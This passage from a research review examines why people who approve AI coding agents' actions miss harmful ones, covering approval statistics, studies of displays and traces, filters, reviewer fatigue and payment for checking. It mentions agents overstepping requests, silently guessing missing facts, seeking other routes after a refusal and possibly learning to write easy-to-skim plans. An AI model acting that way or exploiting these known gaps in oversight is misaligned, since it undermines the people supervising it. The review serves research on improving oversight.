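Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Testers missed about 83% even early on, so any effect that builds up during a session can explain only a small part of the misses.

The fall could be a vigilance decrement. It could also be a low-prevalence effect that developed as testers learned from 50 harmless prompts not to expect a dangerous one. Or approving may have become a habit, like pressing the key in the SART.

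A rest just before a late command would help separate the first two explanations, as it would for late automation failures. Showing testers several dangerous commands early on would change their expectations without shortening the session, and making them type a different word for each approval would interrupt the habit. Anthropic reports no comparisons of this kind.

Differences between testers could also have contributed. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so we can't compare anyone's early and late answers. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers received the command late, or whether its timing was random.

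### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier article. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently don't approve everything without looking. The difference doesn't prove that they review single actions badly, because a plan probably contains more to object to, and users may reject one just because they prefer another approach. If 97% of the proposed actions were fine, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

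Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that an agent can use to do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that people do approve harmful actions in real work. The difference between the two rates may not be due to the mode itself, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen different modes for different kinds of task.

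Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because they used agents more heavily.

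Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers rarely watched agents at work and relied on reviewing the final output. They suggest this was because developers gave the agents small tasks, which finished quickly.

### When reading the prompt isn't enough

A person can read a prompt attentively and still have no way of telling that the action is harmful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by naming a script but not what the script would do. (Some reports had both problems.)

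In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much better people check an agent's actions when they have more information. In one of their examples, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the file name and the recipient all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

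Eighty volunteers, 20 per display, each answered 12 prompts, half of them harmful:

| What the display showed | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
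| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Rarity can't explain these misses, because half the proposals were harmful. The short description left out both the user's rule and the agent's earlier steps, so people who saw only that often had little information to judge by. By a rough calculation, people were better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones with the consequence display than with the short description (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8), and they were also readier to refuse proposals (c fell from about 0.8 to 0.2).

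Most of the improvement came from adding facts. It is uncertain whether organising them around the consequence helped further. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organising them this way reduced harmful approvals by about eight percentage points, but the interval ranges from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase.

People also disagree about which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.52 among reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent misses may therefore be differences of opinion.

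### Silent defects in finished code

People also have to check an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks. An agent wrote a function for each task, and participants could read, run and change it before submitting it. The code had to pass automatic tests, which participants knew covered only basic functionality.

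The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a blatant defect that made the tests fail, and one had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. In one silent defect, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

People resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to resolve it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

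In 65 of the 71 tasks, people checked the code beyond running the required tests, but often they just reran the example they already had or asked the agent to check its own work. Their targeted checks produced evidence of the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they didn't realise what the evidence meant.

People did better in the second round, whereas performance fell in Anthropic's experiment. Between the two rounds, people saw how their first three solutions had done, so many learned that they had missed a defect. They had also had more practice. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people wrongly changed correct code, so greater suspicion could account for part of the gain.

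A blatant defect may have made people more alert for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This would resemble the short-lived benefit of bursts of weapons in baggage search, but the second figure comes from only six people. The silent defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with people resolving the hardest in 1 of 12 attempts and the easiest in 9 of 12.

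Beginning programmers resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People with more experience using agents did no better than those with less.

### Checking a record of the agent's steps

Many agents display a *trace*, a running record of their steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces help people find errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, answers questions and does errands by operating a web browser.

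In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it guessed. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. People found the trace long and repetitive.

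The second study compared three shorter summaries. People judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

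For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each person judged four answers with the new display and four with the original trace, and half the answers were wrong. People were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the trace. The reported averages imply that they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each, so the small gain came entirely from accepting more correct answers.

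When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one. The new display put green ticks beside requirements that the agent had classed as met, even if they weren't, and these ticks may have reassured people.

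### Varying how often the agent errs

None of these experiments deliberately varied the share of cases that were harmful or faulty. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer, though for a different purpose. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

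One group answered a prompt for every action, and 39% of those prompts were for unrequested actions. For another group, an AI model had already approved eight of the requested actions, so 70% of the remaining prompts were for unrequested ones. The second group approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If rarity were the main cause of misses, the second group should have approved fewer.

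This is a poor test of the effect of rarity, because unrequested actions were common in both groups. People in the second group may also have relied on the model to deal with anything dangerous. Some of the approvals were hardly mistakes. For example, 88% of the first group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing whether the agent could take them freely, had to ask first or could never take them. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Choosing to be asked evidently didn't make them more likely to refuse.

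Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, varied how often an AI tool erred, but measured people's willingness to use the tool rather than how many errors people caught. They showed 577 people ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

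People therefore adjusted their expectations to the error rate, although five times as many errors lowered their bids by less than a quarter. The experimenters also told them about every error the tool made. But a reviewer who misses harmful proposals sees fewer errors than the agent makes, and so could come to trust it too much.

Records from the code-sharing site GitHub show reviewers becoming more lenient towards agents over a longer period. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. The reviews were by 400 people who had each done at least ten of them. The overall approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half, and reviewers wrote fewer comments. Approval of changes written by human programmers fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more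 lenient in general.

This change took place over as long as seven months, so it is not a vigilance decrement. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, because they expect people whose trust was justified to approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. That argument is weak, because justified trust is also a reason to inspect less, and better code leaves less to comment on. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, which may have improved their code. Yu and colleagues did not measure how many defects the changes contained, so the records can't show whether reviewers were missing more of them.

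## What the findings predict for a person approving agent actions

No study of AI agents has isolated the effect of rarity, so the four predictions below come from research on other tasks. They apply to a person who answers approval prompts one at a time, knows roughly how rare harm is, and seldom hears about a miss.

### Four predictions and what would refute them

The rarer harmful proposals become, the larger the share of them a reviewer will approve. The main reason to expect this is that Caruso and colleagues found a large criterion shift in searches for rare targets, with almost no change in sensitivity. If approval works the same way, reviewers will also refuse fewer harmless proposals. Researchers could test the first prediction by giving two groups of reviewers the same 20 harmful proposals in sessions of 100 prompts. One group would see all 20 in a single session, and the other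 would see one per session over 20 sessions. If both groups approved the same share of the harmful proposals, the prediction would be wrong.

The lack of feedback is the best reason to doubt this prediction. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study, volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When targets were rare, volunteers who got feedback became stricter about what they counted as a target, but without feedback the effect reversed slightly. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes feedback as affecting the direction of the shift when people don't already know how common targets are. The students studied by Epping and colleagues did know the rate, and they missed half of the rare cancerous cells without feedback. The prediction is therefore safer for an experienced user than for a newcomer who doesn't know how often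 agents go wrong.

Reviewers will miss the rarest kinds of harmful proposal most often, as people did with petrol cans and fireworks in the search for banned items. Someone used to refusing file deletions may overlook a proposal that makes a private database public. A test would make each kind of harm common for half the reviewers and rare for the rest. The prediction would fail if reviewers caught each kind equally often whether it was common or rare.

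Comparing different kinds of harm within one stream isn't enough, because some are harder to recognise. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task to read things like stored credentials. This difference could be entirely due to how obvious the danger was.

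Reviewers will also catch fewer harmful proposals late in a long run of prompts. Anthropic's testers caught fewer late in a run, and in the game, miss rates fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end. But players were running out of time by then, which could have made them careless. A better test would have no deadline and place the harmful prompt at a random point for each person. If the catch rate stayed level, that would count against the prediction.

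A break alone will do little about misses caused by rarity. In the skin-lesion study, people who had judged a block of rare lesions with feedback kept a stricter criterion in the next block. A criterion that carries over to new images is unlikely to reset during a break. The prediction would be wrong if rested reviewers caught rare harmful proposals as often as reviewers who saw harmful proposals frequently.

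### Where approving differs from screening

A reviewer has to read a command and work out what it would do, whereas a screener may recognise a gun at a glance. The experiments on faces, fingerprints and phishing emails are therefore probably closer to the reviewer's task than those on how targets attract the eye. Still, like a screener who ends a search early, a reviewer can stop reading too soon.

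A command's harm may also be visible only in context. Three commands in Wauters's game ran scripts with familiar names, and the history log above the prompt showed what the dangerous part would do. Players missed these 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of a similar type. Rarity can't explain the higher miss rate, because about 34% of the game's commands were threats. Many players probably never read the log. In other cases, even the log wouldn't show whether a command is safe. Players split almost evenly over a command to read a settings file, which is harmless for people who keep no passwords there.

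Approval prompts interrupt a developer who is trying to do something else, whereas screening is a screener's whole job. The flight simulation, in which people missed failures mainly when they had other work to do, is therefore a better comparison than screening. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Agents also look for another way to proceed after a refusal, so a reviewer who refuses a harmful proposal may have to catch the same harm again in a different form.

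Neither job offers much feedback on misses. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals and fake IDs, points out that real screeners can't get feedback after every decision, because nobody would need them if the right answer were already known. Reviewers of agents often learn about false alarms, since a needless refusal holds up their own work. In the game, players refused a routine command to clear old build files 45% of the time. A developer who did that at work would soon have a reason to approve more readily.

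### What the testers' refusals could mean

The testers' refusals of dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5%. Without their false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether this reflects lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion or more lapses. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers had refused safe commands at that rate throughout, their d′ would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2, and they would have almost completely lost the ability to recognise danger.

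Other false-alarm rates give very different results:

| Part of the session | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless prompts refused (assumed) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 3% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Late, same false-alarm rate | 5% | 3% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Late, stricter criterion only | 5% | 0.5% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Late, seven in ten prompts approved unread | 5% | 0.9% | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The 3% and the other two percentages come from different people doing different work. Ordinary users were working on their own projects, and some of their refusals were probably justified. The d′ of 0.2 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's ability.

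Only false alarms from the testers' own sessions could distinguish lost sensitivity from a stricter criterion. If 100 testers each answered 20 harmless prompts late in a session, they would refuse about 60 of the 2,000 in the lost-sensitivity scenario and about 10 in the stricter-criterion scenario, which is an easy difference to see. If they left some prompts unread, they would refuse about 18, which is harder to tell from 10. To separate these lapses from strictness, researchers would also need commands that vary in how obviously dangerous they are, as in the experiments with psychometric curves.

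### When a filter pays

An automatic filter can make harmful proposals more common among those a person reviews. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A filter forwards 500 to a reviewer, including nine of the harmful ones, and approves the rest itself. The prevalence of harmful proposals among those the reviewer sees rises from 0.1% to 1.8%, but one harmful action runs without review.

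A reviewer who would catch 45% of the harmful actions without the filter stops 4.5 of the ten on average. To stop as many with the filter, the same person has to catch 50% of the nine. In general, the filter pays when

hit rate with the filter > hit rate without it ÷ 0.9

A reviewer who already catches more than 90% of bad actions can't make up for the one that the filter lets through, but few people could keep up that rate over 10,000 prompts. The median review time with the most effective display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was 33 seconds. At that pace, 10,000 prompts would take about 92 hours, and the 500 left after filtering would take less than five.

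The change in prevalence could easily provide the required gain. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 1.5 catches 31% of harmful proposals. The filter helps if that rate rises above 34%, which takes a drop in c of only about 0.1. If c changed with the odds of a target at the rate estimated from the 2005 search experiment, it would fall by nearly 0.6, and the reviewer would catch about 53%, or nearly five of the nine. This estimate extrapolates to prevalences well below those in the experiment, but the filter would help even if c fell much less.

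The filter could also make the reviewer's task harder, because the 491 harmless actions it forwards are the ones that look suspicious. If d′ dropped from 2 to about 1, the gain would disappear. Reviewers might also rely on the filter to catch anything serious, as some people in Yan's experiment may have done. People there who set their own rules answered about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who approved every action individually.

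### A simulated reviewer who tires

Filtering might also help by keeping the reviewer fresh. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of prompts reaches a fixed capacity. Each further prompt lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer reaches that minimum at the 90th prompt.

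An AI model scored 125 agent actions for risk. The simulation forwarded those above a threshold to the reviewer and let the rest run. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of forwarded actions that let the least danger through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to forward | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when forwarding everything |
|---|---|---|---|
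| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Forwarding everything was worse because low-risk actions used up attention that the reviewer needed for dangerous ones. This result holds only if the risk scores are better than chance. Even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, so if the system chose which actions to forward at random, each extra review would on average stop some danger, and forwarding everything would be best.

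Turan presents the result as a consequence of the assumed fatigue, not as a finding about people. The assumptions also differ greatly from ordinary approval work. Of the 125 actions, 83 counted as dangerous, so harm wasn't rare, and the simulated reviewer's reliability depended on the number of prompts but not on how many were harmful. The reviewer never recovered with rest and started out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on.

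Even so, the same fatigue rule can be applied to the filter example. With a capacity of 50 and no rest, this reviewer would catch about 2.1 of the ten harmful actions in the full stream and 2.8 of the nine in the filtered one. The filter would therefore help by reducing fatigue, even if the reviewer's criterion stayed the same.

### Paying someone to check

Some reviewers may decide that careful checking isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this problem gets worse as AI improves, because it costs more to motivate people to look for errors that rarely occur. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

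In their model, an AI system gives a wrong answer with probability p. A worker can submit the answer unchanged or check it first, and the employer can't see which. Suppose checking catches every error but takes effort the worker values at 10 cents, and the employer pays for each correct answer. If p is 1%, checking raises the chance of payment by one percentage point, so it is worthwhile only if a correct answer pays at least $10. If p is 0.1%, the payment has to be at least $100. The employer pays this for nearly every answer, because nearly all of them are correct even without checking.

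If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the required payment grows in proportion to 1/p. More complex pay rules, such as a large bonus for near-perfect accuracy, may slow this growth, but Yin and colleagues prove that the payment still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

The proof assumes that workers know p and choose their effort rationally, that pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, and that employers can't fine anyone. An employer who could identify the errors a worker had corrected could instead pay $100 per corrected error, which averages 10 cents an answer at one error per 1,000 answers. But someone would have to establish which corrections were justified.

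Yin and colleagues propose planting wrong AI answers in a known share of tasks and paying a bonus for each one caught. If 2% of tasks contain a planted error, a $5 bonus averages 10 cents per task, which covers a 10-cent check however rarely the AI makes errors of its own. The method works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones. The planted errors are a paid form of probe trial, and because they make errors more common, they could also make people more willing to flag an answer as wrong.

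Without such a scheme, an organisation might limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Checking takes less effort when AI has predictable weak spots, because people know where to look.

A developer who approves an agent's actions usually isn't paid per correct answer, but faces a similar calculation. At $60 an hour, a 33-second check costs 55 cents. If checks catch half of harmful proposals and one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, checking is worthwhile only when the average harmful action would cost more than $1,100. At the filter's prevalence of 1.8%, that threshold drops to about $61. Skipping checks may therefore make sense for someone with little to lose, but not for an employer whose customer database is at risk. Incentives can't explain every miss, though, because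 people who are trying hard also miss rare targets.

### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more plans and logs than anyone can read, so users take shortcuts when approving actions, such as trusting that an agent will follow its stated plan. As users hand over more work, they get less practice at the judgement needed to spot mistakes. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

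There is good evidence that current designs make careful review difficult, including the experiments in which people approved harmful actions because the prompt left out essential facts. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Much of it comes from people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays, or who report losing concentration, rather than from reviewers who have become worse at recognising harmful proposals. The training loop is a plausible risk that Mitchell and colleagues infer from related problems. The rarity of harmful proposals is also a simpler explanation for many misses.

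Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Some evidence favours adaptation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Their oversight may be changing rather than weakening, although the number of interruptions doesn't show whether those interruptions stop harmful actions.

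Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but they doubt that explanations help people who are too tired to read them. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that better displays can help a lot, at least over 12 prompts.

The proposed remedies include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors. A reviewer who missed an error would take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Planted errors may reduce misses caused by rarity more than breaks would. They would also help to interpret one of the proposed warning signs, a drop in review time while approval rates stay the same. The drop could mean that the reviewer has stopped reading or has become faster with practice.

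To test whether overseeing an agent erodes the ability to recognise harmful actions, researchers could assign some developers to approve an agent's actions for several months and others to do similar work without an agent. Before and after those months, both groups would judge the same mix of harmful and harmless proposals while rested. A larger fall in d′ (sensitivity) among the approvers would support the claim that oversight does lasting damage. A rise in c (the response criterion) alone would mean that they could still recognise harm but had become more reluctant to refuse.
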